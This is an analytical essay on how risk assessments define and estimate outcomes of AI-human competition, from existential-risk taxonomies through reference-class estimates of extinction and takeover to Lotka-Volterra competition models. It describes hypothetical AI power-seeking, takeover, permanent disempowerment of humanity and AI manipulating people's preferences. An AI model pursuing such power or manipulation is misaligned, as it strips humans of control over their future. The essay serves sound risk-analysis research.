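# Defining and classifying the outcomes of competition between AI and humans in risk analysis

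## What counts as an outcome, and how outcomes overlap

Competition between AI systems and humans is a contest for resources, such as money, computing power, energy and land, and for control over decisions, such as what a company builds or how a government spends. AI systems gain whenever they acquire resources or control that humans would otherwise have had. Philosophers, computer scientists and forecasters differ widely in their estimates of how likely this contest is to end badly. They also disagree about which outcomes are bad. Some count AI systems gaining control of resources, some count humans losing influence over events, and some count only human deaths.

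Neither side needs to be hostile. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) describes a scenario in which people ask a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem. The machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked the question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains that, depending on its objective, a system may do better with more resources, uninterrupted operation and more freedom to act, so these can become useful to it even when nobody made them its goal. The paper does not claim that every capable AI system must seek power. The humans may have equally ordinary motives. A bank that hands its lending decisions to software because the software makes fewer errors moves a little control from people to machines without intending any harm.

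### Three outcomes and a compound one

Resource acquisition means that AI systems gain control of money, computing power, energy, land or other means that humans would otherwise control. Loss of influence means that humans become less able to shape what happens, whether or not anyone is physically harmed. A severe loss of influence by humanity as a whole is called disempowerment, and it is permanent if humanity has no realistic way to regain its influence. Philosophers draw finer distinctions among kinds of disempowerment, which matter for Joe Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI could cause it. Human death ranges from a single fatal accident to extinction, the death of all humans. An "AI takeover" combines resource acquisition with loss of influence, because AI systems come to hold decisive power over the world. Authors disagree on whether a takeover must be violent, unwanted or permanent,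 so the term is unclear unless its user defines it.

"Existential catastrophe" covers several end states. Bostrom arrived at it by sorting risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Terminal harm either wipes out its targets or permanently damages them so badly that the life they hoped for is largely out of reach. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and their outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Even a worldwide Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade would be endurable in this scheme, because humanity could eventually recover.

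Only one of Bostrom's four classes of existential disaster requires extinction. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster. In a "crunch", human life goes on but humanity can never develop into a posthuman civilisation, one that has far outgrown present human abilities. In a "shriek", such a civilisation arises but occupies a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation also arises but gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything people value.

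Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defined existential risks by their effect on humanity, as risks that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He excluded new dark ages, however terrible, if humanity could recover from them. He sorted the remaining outcomes into a world without humans, a world without civilisation or any means of rebuilding it, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value.

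Bostrom's and Ord's definitions can classify the same AI outcome differently. Earth-originating intelligent life might include machines, so a thriving civilisation of AI systems could preserve the potential in Bostrom's definition while ending the potential in Ord's, at least on a narrow reading of "humanity". Bostrom evidently did not think that any surviving machine would do, since he listed the solar-system calculator among the bangs. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds that extinction and existential catastrophe can each occur without the other. A totalitarian regime that used advanced technology to control the world forever would leave humans alive and still be about as bad as extinction. The replacement of humans by AI systems need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the successors are intelligent and sentient, meaning that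 their lives can go well or badly for them. Greaves also observes that humanity will die out eventually, if only when the universe runs down, so the concern is premature extinction.

Human extinction is a matter of fact, but whether an existential catastrophe has happened depends partly on a value judgement about which futures were worth having. Writers more often use "existential risk" to mean only human extinction, according to *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the technology ethics institute IEET. Two people who each put existential risk from AI at 10% may therefore disagree about how likely humans are to survive.

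### Five choices that make an outcome measurable

"Humans lose out to AI" is too vague to check. Operationalising an outcome means stating it so that an observer could measure it or judge that it had happened. An operational version might be "before 2100, misaligned AI systems gain control of more than half of the world's computing power, and humans do not get it back within 50 years". (A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend.) This version specifies a quantity, a threshold, a time horizon, a restriction on causes and a test of permanence. Changing any of these can change the probability a lot, even if nobody's views about AI have changed.

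The quantity here is a share of computing power, but it could equally be a share of wealth, electricity or land, and these need not move together. "Control" also needs a definition. Software already executes many financial trades, but its owners can switch it off, so an analyst who counts assets under automated management will get a much larger number than one who counts only assets that no human can reclaim. Influence is even harder to measure. Sienicki and Sienicki write it as a function of time, H(t), which runs from 0, where humans have no meaningful agency, to 1, where their influence is strong. They acknowledge that this scale indicates a direction and is not a calibrated measure. It also does not specify whose influence counts, so a world in which a thousand people direct every AI system and eight billion have no say could score high or low. Deaths are much easier to count, which may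 be one reason assessments so often use them instead.

Even thresholds based on deaths differ widely. *Extinction of the human species* cites two definitions of a global catastrophe. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković set the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation sets it at the deaths of 10% of the world's population. That is around 800 million people today, about 80 times Bostrom and Ćirković's figure. Thresholds in laws and company rules on AI are generally far lower.

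Historical death tolls give some idea of how much the choice of threshold matters. Wikipedia's lists of wars, forced labour, famines, epidemics and natural disasters include 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population at the time within a decade. All 11 were wars, famines or epidemics, and they occurred at a rate of about 2% a year. The rate is about 0.2% a year for events that killed at least 10%, and about 8% a year for those that killed at least 0.1%. The table converts these rates into probabilities over two horizons, assuming that each year is independent.

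| Share of humanity killed within a decade | Rate per year since 1500 | Chance of at least one in 25 years | Chance of at least one in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 8% | 88% | over 99% |
| 1% | about 2% | 40% | 87% |
| 10% | about 0.2% | 5% | 18% |

An analyst could thus report a 5% or an 87% chance of "a global catastrophe" from the same historical record. That record is rough, since many of the old death tolls are guesses, chroniclers surely missed some events, and the decades since about 1950 have been unusually calm. The estimate in the 10% row is the weakest, because a rate of 0.2% a year over five centuries amounts to a single event.

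No event in the record supports extending the pattern to extinction. A death toll of 10% occurs at one tenth the rate of a 1% toll, and the same rule would put the death of everyone at 0.02% a year. Sienicki and Sienicki give a reason to distrust that extrapolation. People are dispersed across the globe, they depend on infrastructure to different degrees, and some would adapt, so whatever devastates the world's institutions would need some additional mechanism to kill all the survivors.

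The time horizon affects which outcomes count, as well as how probable they are. A disaster in 2050 from which humanity has fully recovered by 2090 counts if the question is whether a disaster happens at any time before 2100, but not if the question is about the state of the world on the last day of 2099. A question about a permanent outcome needs to specify both when the loss must begin and how long it must last, and "by 2100" usually refers only to when it begins.

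The definition of an outcome should state which causes count, but this is often left to the reader. Suppose that a terrorist group uses an AI system to design a pathogen that kills a billion people. Those deaths would count as deaths from AI but not as deaths from misaligned AI, because the system did exactly what its users wanted. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish four initiating mechanisms: misaligned systems acting on their own, harmful use by humans, failures inside organisations, and competitive pressure to deploy. Even with the categories settled, attribution may be a matter of judgement, because large catastrophes rarely have one cause. On the leading account of the Black Death, changes in climate drove rodents towards populated regions and also caused famines that weakened Europeans before the plague reached them. If an AI-driven economic collapse were followed by a war and then a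 famine, the famine would be no easier to attribute.

Permanence is the hardest of these choices to measure. Greaves gives the example of an AI-facilitated totalitarian takeover that looks certain to last. Someone speaking shortly afterwards would naturally call it an existential catastrophe, but could not know this, since the regime might yet fall. Waiting does not fully solve the problem. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failure to recover by a particular date is evidence of a long disruption, and that a claim of permanence needs further evidence about why recovery would stay out of reach. One option is to use a stand-in for permanence, such as the 50 years above. Greaves explores another, defining the catastrophe by the expected value lost when the event occurs. On that definition, a takeover with a 99% chance of lasting forever could count as a catastrophe immediately, even if luck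 later reversed it. However, whether a catastrophe has happened would then depend on someone's probability estimates.

### Four imagined worlds

The outcomes overlap, but none of them can stand in for another. Four imagined worlds bring this out.

In a world of comfort without control, humans are healthy, numerous and well supplied, but AI systems make every important decision. In a world of mass death and recovery, a conflict with AI systems kills most humans, and the survivors then regain control and rebuild. In a world with no survivors, every human dies. In a world of revocable management, AI systems manage most of the world's wealth on instructions that humans can change or withdraw at any time.

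| World | Resource acquisition | Loss of influence | Human death | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort without control | Yes | Yes, almost total | No | Yes, if it is permanent and drastically curtails humanity's future |
| Mass death and recovery | Perhaps, for a time | For a time | Yes, short of extinction | No, if the recovery is real |
| No survivors | Not necessarily | Yes, since nobody is left to have any | Yes, extinction | Yes, on most definitions |
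| Revocable management | Depends on the meaning of "control" | No, while humans can really revoke | No | No |

One possible outcome is that neither humans nor AI systems survive to hold any resources. For example, a pathogen that AI tools helped to design could kill all humans, and the data centres could shut down a few weeks later for lack of maintenance. No AI system would have gained anything, so an assessment of whether AI systems will come to own the economy can miss human extinction.

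A world in which humans live comfortably but have lost control is the hardest case to judge. Ord told Fitch, who interviewed him about his book, that humanity now controls its own destiny in a way that other species do not. Chimpanzees are intelligent by animal standards, yet they live at the mercy of humans. Humans in the comfortable world would be in a similar position, though treated more kindly. Permanence alone would not make this an existential catastrophe. Ord describes a dystopia as having little or no value, and billions of contented lives might have a good deal. Sienicki and Sienicki say permanent disempowerment can qualify even when people prosper, because they treat meaningful agency as part of what a human future is for. But they concede that the classification depends on normative judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests are represented. Two assessors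 could agree on every fact about this world and still classify it differently if one cares chiefly about welfare and the other chiefly about self-government.

Revocable management can also slide into comfort without control, with no visible event to mark the change. The legal right to withdraw an instruction gives people little control if nobody understands the system well enough to replace it, or if withdrawing the instruction would stop the food supply. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how formal authority can persist after effective influence has gone. Analysts therefore need to examine whether people could still use the power to revoke and live with the result, as well as whether the law grants it.

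Mass death followed by recovery, by contrast, does enormous harm but leaves the future open. It may have happened before. According to some reconstructions of prehistory, the human population fell by 97%, possibly after the Toba supervolcano erupted. If so, everyone alive today descends from the survivors.

### Two classifications compared

Published classifications of AI catastrophes treat these worlds differently. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, count a global catastrophe only if it results in human extinction or the end of civilisation. They explicitly exclude existential risks that only damage humanity's potential, along with technological unemployment and the distortion of human values. The outcome is therefore nearly the same across their several dozen scenarios, which they sort by how the catastrophe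 comes about. One axis is the power of the AI, from narrow systems that excel at a single task, through "young" AI slightly above human level, to "mature" AI that has taken over the Earth. The other is the agency behind the catastrophe: human error, human malice, reckless profit-seeking, the AI system itself, a bad fit between humans and the AI, or the interaction of many agents. A swarm of killer drones falls under narrow AI and human malice, and an AI that kills humans to gain world domination falls under young AI with aims of its own.

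Their table of scenarios doesn't always follow their definition. It includes AI-driven unemployment, which the introduction had ruled out, and an "ascending non-human economy", which sounds more like resource acquisition than the end of civilisation. Such scenarios might lead to extinction through further steps, but then they are causes of the outcome, and counting them as separate catastrophes would inflate any estimate based on the list.

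Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three outcomes. The first is human extinction. The second is irreversible civilisational collapse, in which people survive but permanently lose the capacity to restore a viable civilisation. The third is permanent disempowerment, in which humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over its long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it. An existential outcome occurs when at least one of these three occurs.

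Turchin and Denkenberger's definition and Sienicki and Sienicki's each cover one of the four worlds that the other leaves out. Both include the world with no survivors, and neither includes revocable management. Permanent comfort without control is existential for Sienicki and Sienicki but falls outside Turchin and Denkenberger's definition, since civilisation is in good order. Mass death and recovery falls under Turchin and Denkenberger's wording if the conflict destroyed civilisation before the survivors rebuilt it, because they do not say that the end of civilisation must be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki's wording does not cover that case. A probability for one definition therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the probability for the other.

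Neither paper gives probabilities for its outcomes, but Sienicki and Sienicki explain how such probabilities would combine. Suppose an assessor gives extinction a 2% chance, irreversible collapse 3% and permanent disempowerment 5%, all by the same date. The chance of at least one is 10% only if no two ever occur together, and 5% if extinction and collapse always bring disempowerment. The sum of the three figures is therefore an upper limit, and the largest figure is a lower limit. The actual chance depends on how much the outcomes overlap, which assessors seldom state.

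They also split existential risk by route. Write C for a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI brings about, and E for the event that at least one of the three permanent outcomes occurs. Then

P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E without C).

The middle factor is a conditional probability, the chance of one event given that another has happened. Suppose, for illustration, that the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 20% chance of ending in a permanent outcome. The catastrophe route then contributes 2%. An assessor who stops there assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the last term is zero. The world of comfort without control belongs in that last term if humans drifted into it by delegating one decision after another, because no catastrophe took place.

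## Estimates from past species, states and inventions: extinction against control of resources

Forecasters can estimate the probability of an outcome that has never happened from how often similar events have happened. They call the set of similar past events a reference class and use the frequency of those events as a prior, a starting estimate that they then adjust for whatever is special about the new case. Insurers, for example, set premiums for new drivers using the accident records of other drivers.

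*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) applies the method to artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses human abilities. It won a second prize in the AI Worldviews Contest of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Freitas-Groff calls it a rough, non-academic exercise, and it contains several slips, but it is worth working through because it estimates two different outcomes from the same kinds of precedent.

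He estimates how likely superhuman AI is to cause human extinction, and what share of the resources otherwise available to humans it will come to control, which he calls "takeover". He chose these outcomes because they are precise enough to compare with other events. Biologists can count the species that died out after humans arrived, and economists can measure what governments spend, but nobody has counted the species that lost their long-term potential. In his view, extinction is narrower than existential risk because it leaves out permanent disempowerment and smaller falls in population, while takeover is broader than existential risk because AI control of resources could in theory increase human potential. Takeover as he defines it has no threshold and need not be hostile or permanent. If AI systems ran 20% of the economy on instructions that humans could withdraw, that would count as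 a 20% takeover.

He makes separate estimates for the first ten years of superhuman AI, the first fifty years, and all time. His summary gives the fifty-year extinction results as probabilities "by 2070", but most of the fifty-year figures count from the arrival of superhuman AI, so that date is right only if it arrived around 2020. For someone who expects it in 2040, those figures are estimates for 2090. They are also conditional on its arrival, so an assessor who gives superhuman AI only a 50% chance of arriving in time would have to halve them.

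### What each kind of precedent can inform

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the arrival of newly capable species. The comparison is common in writing about AI. In *Domination*, Butterick quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, the "gorilla problem", in which the ancestors of gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans, and this turned out badly for gorillas. New species are relevant to both extinction and control of resources, since one can ask how many other species they wiped out and how many resources they took. Besides humans, Freitas-Groff looks at great apes, primates in general and invasive mammals. Invasive mammals may not be cleverer than the native animals, but they bring abilities that are new to the ecosystem.

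Other suggested threats to humanity's survival, such as asteroids, supernovae, nuclear war and engineered diseases, are relevant only to extinction. Since none of them has ever killed everyone, the estimates come from physics or from extrapolating a statistical pattern. For instance, researchers fitted a curve to the death tolls of bioterror attacks, and extending it to 8 billion deaths gives a chance of about 1 in 90,000 per year. Seven of the entries, from a report by Pamlin and Armstrong, measure the broader category of "infinite impacts", which includes the end of all human life but also a civilisation that collapses into great suffering and never recovers. Freitas-Groff expects estimates based on this class of threats to be too low for AI, because killing everyone is hard to do by accident and easier for something that pursues a goal.

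Governments and corporations provide evidence only about control of resources. They combine many human minds, so they are arguably the only superhuman agents that already exist. Government spending makes up 44% of GDP in the United States, and corporations hold between 54% and 63% of the world's assets, depending on the measure. The list also includes the 99.9% of people who are citizens of some state, which is an odd measure of resource share because states do not own their citizens.

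Past inventions can inform estimates of extinction risk even though none has caused extinction. Freitas-Groff starts with a 50% chance that a threatening kind of invention ends humanity, and lowers it for each kind that did not. After n kinds that humanity has survived, the chance is 1/(2 + 2n), which is 5% after nine. Surviving nine threats is weak evidence of safety, because humanity would have had a 1% chance of surviving them all even if each had carried a 40% risk of extinction. For takeover, he uses the chance that a major invention transforms the world as writing or the Industrial Revolution did. That chance is about 18% for inventions that might have looked transformative in advance, and about 1% for historic inventions generally.

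He trusts the estimates from current AI systems and defective products least. To estimate the chance of extinction from current AI, he fitted curves to the death tolls in a database of AI incidents and extended them to 8 billion, but there were few fatal incidents and none of the curves passed a test of fit. The result also depends on whether incidents are counted per company or across all companies. Only 0.03% of AI companies since 1982 have had a "critical" incident, one that killed or nearly killed many people or seriously disrupted national or global interests. But if history reran with that rate for every company, at least one such incident would occur 99% of the time. For control of resources, he extrapolates from forecasts of automation, mainly a 2017 McKinsey report, though a firm that automates a task usually keeps control of it. He also uses defective products as a stand-in for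 extinction, with figures ranging from the 58.5% of car models recalled within 50 years to a one-in-five-billion chance of dying from recalled meat.

The table gives the fifty-year averages as he reports them, with the arithmetic mean before the geometric mean.

| Reference class | Extinction | Share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | 6.7% / 0.52% | 6.0% / 0.014% |
| Known extinction threats | 0.005% / 0.0004% | Not used |
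| Governments and corporations | Not used | 20% / 29% |
| Past inventions | 3.9% / 2.8% | 14% / 9.2% (chance of transformation) |
| Current AI | 0.07% / 0.14% | 31% / 56% |
| Defective products | 2.3% / 0.06% | Not used |
| Weighted average of the classes | 3.75% / 0.032% | 15.7% / 25.8% |

### From 67% to 0.9%

The study's highest extinction estimate comes from the megafauna, the large animals that humans met as they spread around the world. After humans arrived, 67% of megafauna genera (groups of closely related species) died out. If superhuman AI affects other species as humans did, and humanity fares like an average genus of large animals, humanity's chance of extinction is 67%.

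But humans are not the only intelligent animals, and Freitas-Groff knows of no other species that has caused widespread extinctions. There are four living genera of great apes, including humans. If humans wiped out 67% of the megafauna and the other three genera wiped out none, the average is 67% ÷ 4, or about 17%. Counting all 72 primate genera as intelligent lowers the average to 67% ÷ 72, or about 0.9%.

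The appropriate figure is 67% if AI turns out to be as exceptional as humans were, and 0.9% if it resembles a primate genus picked at random. The fossil record does not show which is right. In support of the lower figure, Freitas-Groff cites Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them. In support of the higher figure, he concedes that the one destructive case is also the most intelligent one, and AI would be more intelligent still.

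Smaller choices also change the estimate. If he had counted only species, he would have started from 50% and divided by the number of great ape species (8) or primate species (450), ending at 6% or 0.1%. If he had looked only at today's mammals, of all sizes, he would have started from the 16% of species that could die out within a century. Other human species, such as the Neanderthals, lived more like *Homo sapiens* than mammoths did and might be a closer match for humans facing AI, but climate change and interbreeding make it hard to tell how many of them *Homo sapiens* killed off.

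Megafauna losses also varied by region. Africa, where humans evolved, and Eurasia, where they spread early, lost 11% to 26% of their megafauna. The Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, lost 62% to 80%. Freitas-Groff sees this as a historical parallel to the worry that AI abilities might jump too quickly for anyone to adapt.

### How fast AI would act

The megafauna died out over tens of thousands of years, so an estimate for fifty years needs an assumption about speed. Freitas-Groff uses two timescales. The biological one assumes that AI has its effects at the pace of a new species. Humans wiped out almost nothing in their first fifty years, so he multiplies the 67% by zero.

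The computational clock measures time by the amount of computing done. He estimates how many computations all human brains had performed by the time of the megafauna extinctions. He then uses a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate that computers have about a 25% chance of performing as many within ten years of superhuman AI's arrival, and a 100% chance within fifty. Multiplying the 67% by these chances gives 17% over ten years and 67% over fifty. He recommends giving the clocks equal weight, which lowers the estimates to 8% and 34%.

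The computational clock assumes that a system that thinks faster also changes the world faster, but Freitas-Groff notes that persuading or killing large numbers of people may take time. *Things usually end slowly*, a forum post whose author has low confidence in its findings, similarly reports that species and empires have usually taken years, decades or millennia to disappear. Anyone who fully accepts the biological clock gets an estimate of zero from the human precedent for extinction within fifty years, but this estimate does not cover later extinction.

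### Two averages of the same numbers

An arithmetic mean is the sum of the estimates divided by their number. Freitas-Groff's geometric mean uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. He multiplies the odds, takes the appropriate root and converts the result back into a probability. With equal weights, the estimates of 67%, 17% and 0.9% have an arithmetic mean of 28% and a geometric mean of 14%.

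The gap between the arithmetic and geometric means grows when the estimates span many orders of magnitude. A single estimate of 50% can dominate the arithmetic mean, while a single estimate of one in a trillion can greatly lower the geometric mean. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with the next-lowest estimate. Across all his extinction classes, the arithmetic mean is 3.75% and the geometric mean is 0.032%, a more than hundredfold difference that comes entirely from the choice of averaging method.

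The geometric mean of odds comes from work on pooling several people's forecasts, but the weights here apply to classes of past cases. An assessor who takes each weight as the probability that its class is the right guide to AI should prefer the higher figure, which is the arithmetic mean, because it follows from the rules of probability.

### The headline results and the slips behind them

Freitas-Groff's mean estimates range from about 0.03% to 4% for the probability of extinction by 2070, and from about 16% to 26% for the share of resources under AI control. He also gives wider ranges of defensible priors, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction and from 5% to 60% for control.

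The 26% figure for resource control over fifty years is probably a misprint. The geometric mean is 0.8% over ten years and 3.3% over all time, so the fifty-year figure should fall near or between those values, but the table lists 25.8%. A misplaced decimal point would explain this. If the correct figure is 2.58%, the headline range for resource control would be about 3% to 16%.

Other entries cannot be right. For the AI share of the economy after fifty years, the mean of 30.5% is below the stated minimum of 34.3%, and every estimate in the detailed list is above 52%. The ten-year minimum for this share, 58.8%, is higher than the maximum, 36.1%. For extinction from current AI, the geometric mean of 0.139% exceeds the maximum of 0.104%, apparently because the maximum is left over from the ten-year calculation. The mean extinction estimate for the species class is 6.7% in the summary but 8.2%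 in the body of the study. Correcting these errors would change the totals somewhat, but the average for resource control would still be well above the average for extinction.

### Can the two figures be compared?

The extinction figure is a probability and the resource figure is mostly an expected share, so the two don't show that AI is about four times as likely to take over as to kill everyone. An expected share of 15.7% could mean that AI will certainly control 15.7% of resources, or that it has a 15.7% chance of controlling everything and otherwise controls nothing. The chance that it controls at least half could be anywhere from zero to about 31%, because any higher chance would push the expected share above 15.7%. An assessor who defined takeover as control of most resources could therefore accept Freitas-Groff's average and still think takeover less likely than extinction.

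One can put the figures in the same units by using expected loss. Sienicki and Sienicki use the standard identity that this equals the probability of an event times the average loss if it happens. Extinction takes everyone, so a 3.75% chance of it is an expected loss of 3.75% of humanity, which one can compare with an expected 15.7% of resources. However, the resource average also includes some probabilities that an invention transforms the world, and an invention such as the printing press could transform Europe without controlling its resources. Freitas-Groff admits that counting these as control is quite a different way of thinking about it.

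The gap between the two outcomes also depends on which precedents each average includes. Newly capable species, the class he trusts most, show almost no gap, with estimates of 6.7% for extinction and 6.0% for control of resources over fifty years, and 8.9% and 12% over all time. The overall gap comes largely from the other classes. Only the resource average includes governments and corporations, which raise it, and only the extinction average includes asteroids and supernovae, which lower it. Past inventions and current AI also show a gap, but in each case the study measures transformation or automation rather than control.

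Even within the species class, the share of resources depends heavily on the denominator. Humans and their domesticated animals make up 0.016% of all living matter by weight and 4% of animal matter, and the study uses both figures. Rollo, in *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, cites a figure of 95% for humans and livestock as a share of mammals alone, which is almost 6,000 times the first figure. An assessor would have to decide what AI and humans are competing for before comparing AI's future share with any of these figures.

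Freitas-Groff says that existential risk, including permanent disempowerment, should fall between his two ranges. The lower limit is reasonable for anyone who counts every human extinction as an existential catastrophe. The upper limit would hold if AI controlled all resources in every existential catastrophe, because the expected share would then be at least the probability of catastrophe. Otherwise, it can fail. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI systems permanently disempower humanity while controlling half of its resources, and that AI controls nothing in any other case. The expected share is 15%, but existential risk is 30%. Extinction that left no AI system running would also raise existential risk without raising AI's share. The figure for resource control also doesn't imply any existential risk beyond extinction, since humans might be able to withdraw all of that control.

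### Whether such precedents tell us anything about AI

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of estimate in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecast from past events is only as good as the similarity between the process that produced those events and the process that will produce the new one. For coin tosses, the similarity is nearly perfect. For car accidents, the choice of data might change the estimate by 20%, which is accurate enough for an insurer. Political upheavals are harder to forecast, and extinction from AI has even less in common with past events. Narayanan and Kapoor list animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as attempted precedents, and say that none of these provides any evidence about whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

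They make an exception for asteroids, because astronomers can extrapolate to impacts that nobody has recorded. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, and physics relates an asteroid's size to how often one like it hits and how much damage it does. No such theory relates an AI system's abilities to the number of people it kills. Freitas-Groff's attempt to extrapolate from AI incident data to 8 billion deaths supports this point, as he largely acknowledges.

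Part of the objection does not apply to Freitas-Groff's study, which assumes that superhuman AI arrives and does not estimate whether it will. The objection does hold for the question of losing control, on which the megafauna provide no evidence. Nobody built humans, tested them or could switch them off, whereas people may get to design AGI. Freitas-Groff says the species estimates might be too high for this reason, but he has no precedent for estimating by how much.

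He claims less for the method than his headline figures suggest. He expects critics to complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the precedent that suits it, and replies that the exercise at least shows which precedents a high or low estimate needs. In his data, only the human record with large animals gives an extinction probability in the middle or high double digits. Someone who puts the probability at 60% is therefore relying on that record without dividing it among the other apes, or on an argument about AI that doesn't use precedent, while someone who puts it at 0.001% has to explain why AI is more like an asteroid than a new species.

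This seems right, but it supports the list of estimates more than the averages. A mean of 3.75% depends on intuitive weights for the classes, and a government could hardly justify a costly law by citing those weights. Narayanan and Kapoor object to exactly that use. They accept such forecasting as an academic activity, and they agree that past catastrophes and technical breakthroughs can provide qualitative insights. The lack of a good precedent does not make extinction unlikely, because it removes support for a low number as well as for a high one.

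### Other lessons from the same history

More recent writers have mostly used history without calculating frequencies from it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models AI catastrophe alongside economic growth and states that there are no historical precedents, or even close analogies, from which to infer the probabilities. It uses people's stated beliefs instead, including a March 2026 forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that gave extinction or near-extinction by 2100 a 5% chance, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. That falls within Freitas-Groff's range but does not confirm his result, because it covers a slightly broader outcome and a different period.

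Work on AI policy often compares AI to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of that work, reports a complaint that the nuclear case is a sample of one and that the historical record may be biased. The review defends the analogy in a similar way to how Freitas-Groff defends reference classes. It argues that even if the two technologies are not alike, a comparison can warn people what not to do or show why a policy that worked for warheads would fail for software, neither of which requires a probability.

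*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) instead argues from the species record that general intelligence endangers the species that has it. Horseshoe crabs have lasted 450 million years, through four mass extinctions, without threatening their own survival, whereas humans have created several threats to theirs in about 300,000 years. But humans are again a sample of one, and they have not died out. They serve as a warning in this paper and as the survivor in Freitas-Groff's analysis because the paper counts threats, while Freitas-Groff counts extinctions.

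Relations between species also have more than two possible outcomes. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* discusses mutualism, in which both species benefit, and treats the choice among analogies as a question of relative likelihood. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) lists domestication, experimentation, companionship and consumption as ways humans treat animals, and describes how an AI system could "domesticate" people by manipulating their preferences or restricting their autonomy. Cattle have been very successful at avoiding extinction, but they have no control over how humans treat them. Freitas-Groff's tables include them only as part of the biomass that humans control.

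## Mathematical models of competition and coexistence

Past cases show how often newcomers displaced others, but that frequency does not explain under what conditions the losing side could have survived. To study this, modellers write down mathematical rules for how each side grows and affects the other, then work out what follows. This requires no precedent for AI, but it requires numbers that nobody has measured, and modellers may build part of the outcome into the rules.

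### Two populations that need the same resources

The standard model of two species competing for the same resources goes back to Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who published around 1930. With humans and AI as the two populations, it consists of two equations:

growth of H = r_H × H × (1 − (H + a × A) / K_H)

growth of A = r_A × A × (1 − (A + b × H) / K_A)

H and A are the sizes of the human and AI populations, and r_H and r_A are their growth rates when resources are abundant. The carrying capacities K_H and K_A are the largest populations that the resources could support if the other population were absent. The competition coefficient a measures AI's effect on humans as the number of humans who would use as much of what humans need as one unit of AI does. The coefficient b measures humans' effect on AI in the same way. The outer brackets give the share of capacity that is still free. A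 population stops growing when this share reaches zero and shrinks when it is negative.

Who survives depends on whether a few members of one side could multiply after the other side had filled its capacity. Humans could if a × K_A is less than K_H, and AI could if b × K_H is less than K_A. If both conditions hold, both sides persist. If only one holds, that side excludes the other. If neither holds, the outcome depends on the head start, and only then can faster reproduction alone affect who survives, because growth rates appear in neither condition. *Civil Wars* (Affili, Dipierro and colleagues, 2020) states that the head start also decides the outcome when both coefficients are below 1, but by the conditions above, both sides persist in that case if their capacities are equal.

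The following example is purely illustrative. Both sides have a capacity of 100, AI's effect on humans is 0.9, and humans' effect on AI is 0.2. When both sides persist, humans settle at

H = (K_H − a × K_A) / (1 − a × b) = (100 − 90) / (1 − 0.18) = 12.2

and the matching formula for AI gives 80 / 0.82 = 97.6. Humans do not die out, but they lose almost nine tenths of the 100 they would have had without AI. The table shows what happens when only a changes.

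| AI's effect on humans (a) | Humans settle at | AI settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 89 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 98 |
| 0.99 | 1.2 | 99.8 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 100 |

Raising a from 0.9 to 1.1 drives humans to zero. An assessor who counts only extinction would put the first four rows in the same category, although 1.2% of today's population is about 100 million people. Humans also fall to zero if a stays at 0.9 but AI's capacity rises from 100 to 112, perhaps because companies build more power stations and data centres, since a × K_A is then 100.8, which is above the threshold.

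The equations track only population size, which falls whenever births fall short of deaths, so humans could decline to 12 through small families over several centuries. H can also stand for something other than people. Affili and colleagues, for example, apply equations of this kind to the capital of two computer companies. If H were the wealth that humans control, the last row would describe complete resource acquisition by AI, though everyone might still be alive.

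Affili and colleagues also add deliberate attacks to the model, with two human populations in mind. Attacks can bring a losing population to zero in finite time, whereas in the original equations it only approaches zero. However, the aggressor also suffers losses from attacking, and from some starting positions no attack strategy can wipe out the other side.

### Competitive exclusion in nature

The model's main prediction, which ecologists call the principle of competitive exclusion, is that two species can coexist only if they differ in how they use resources. Otherwise, one of them dies out. Charret, Louzada and Costa (2018), in *Individual-based model for coevolving competing populations*, write that experience and observation "massively" corroborate the prediction that competing species either exclude each other or evolve to use different resources. They also report an exception in which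 two species of scarab beetle eat the same food at the same times and places, and are equally abundant, yet neither has displaced the other.

That is fairly weak evidence either way, since the claim of massive support is a remark in the introduction to a modelling paper, not a finding from a survey of field studies. The principle is also hard to test, because biologists who find two species living together can usually find some difference in how they live and then count the pair as support.

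Charret and colleagues tried to produce coexistence in a simulation. They gave each individual a heritable code that affected how well it suited the environment and how strongly it competed with the other species. They also made competition between the species stronger than competition within each, which leads to exclusion in the original equations. The species evolved apart and both survived when each started with 500 individuals, but one died out when each started with 800. The result therefore depended on whether the species had time to diverge before one died out.

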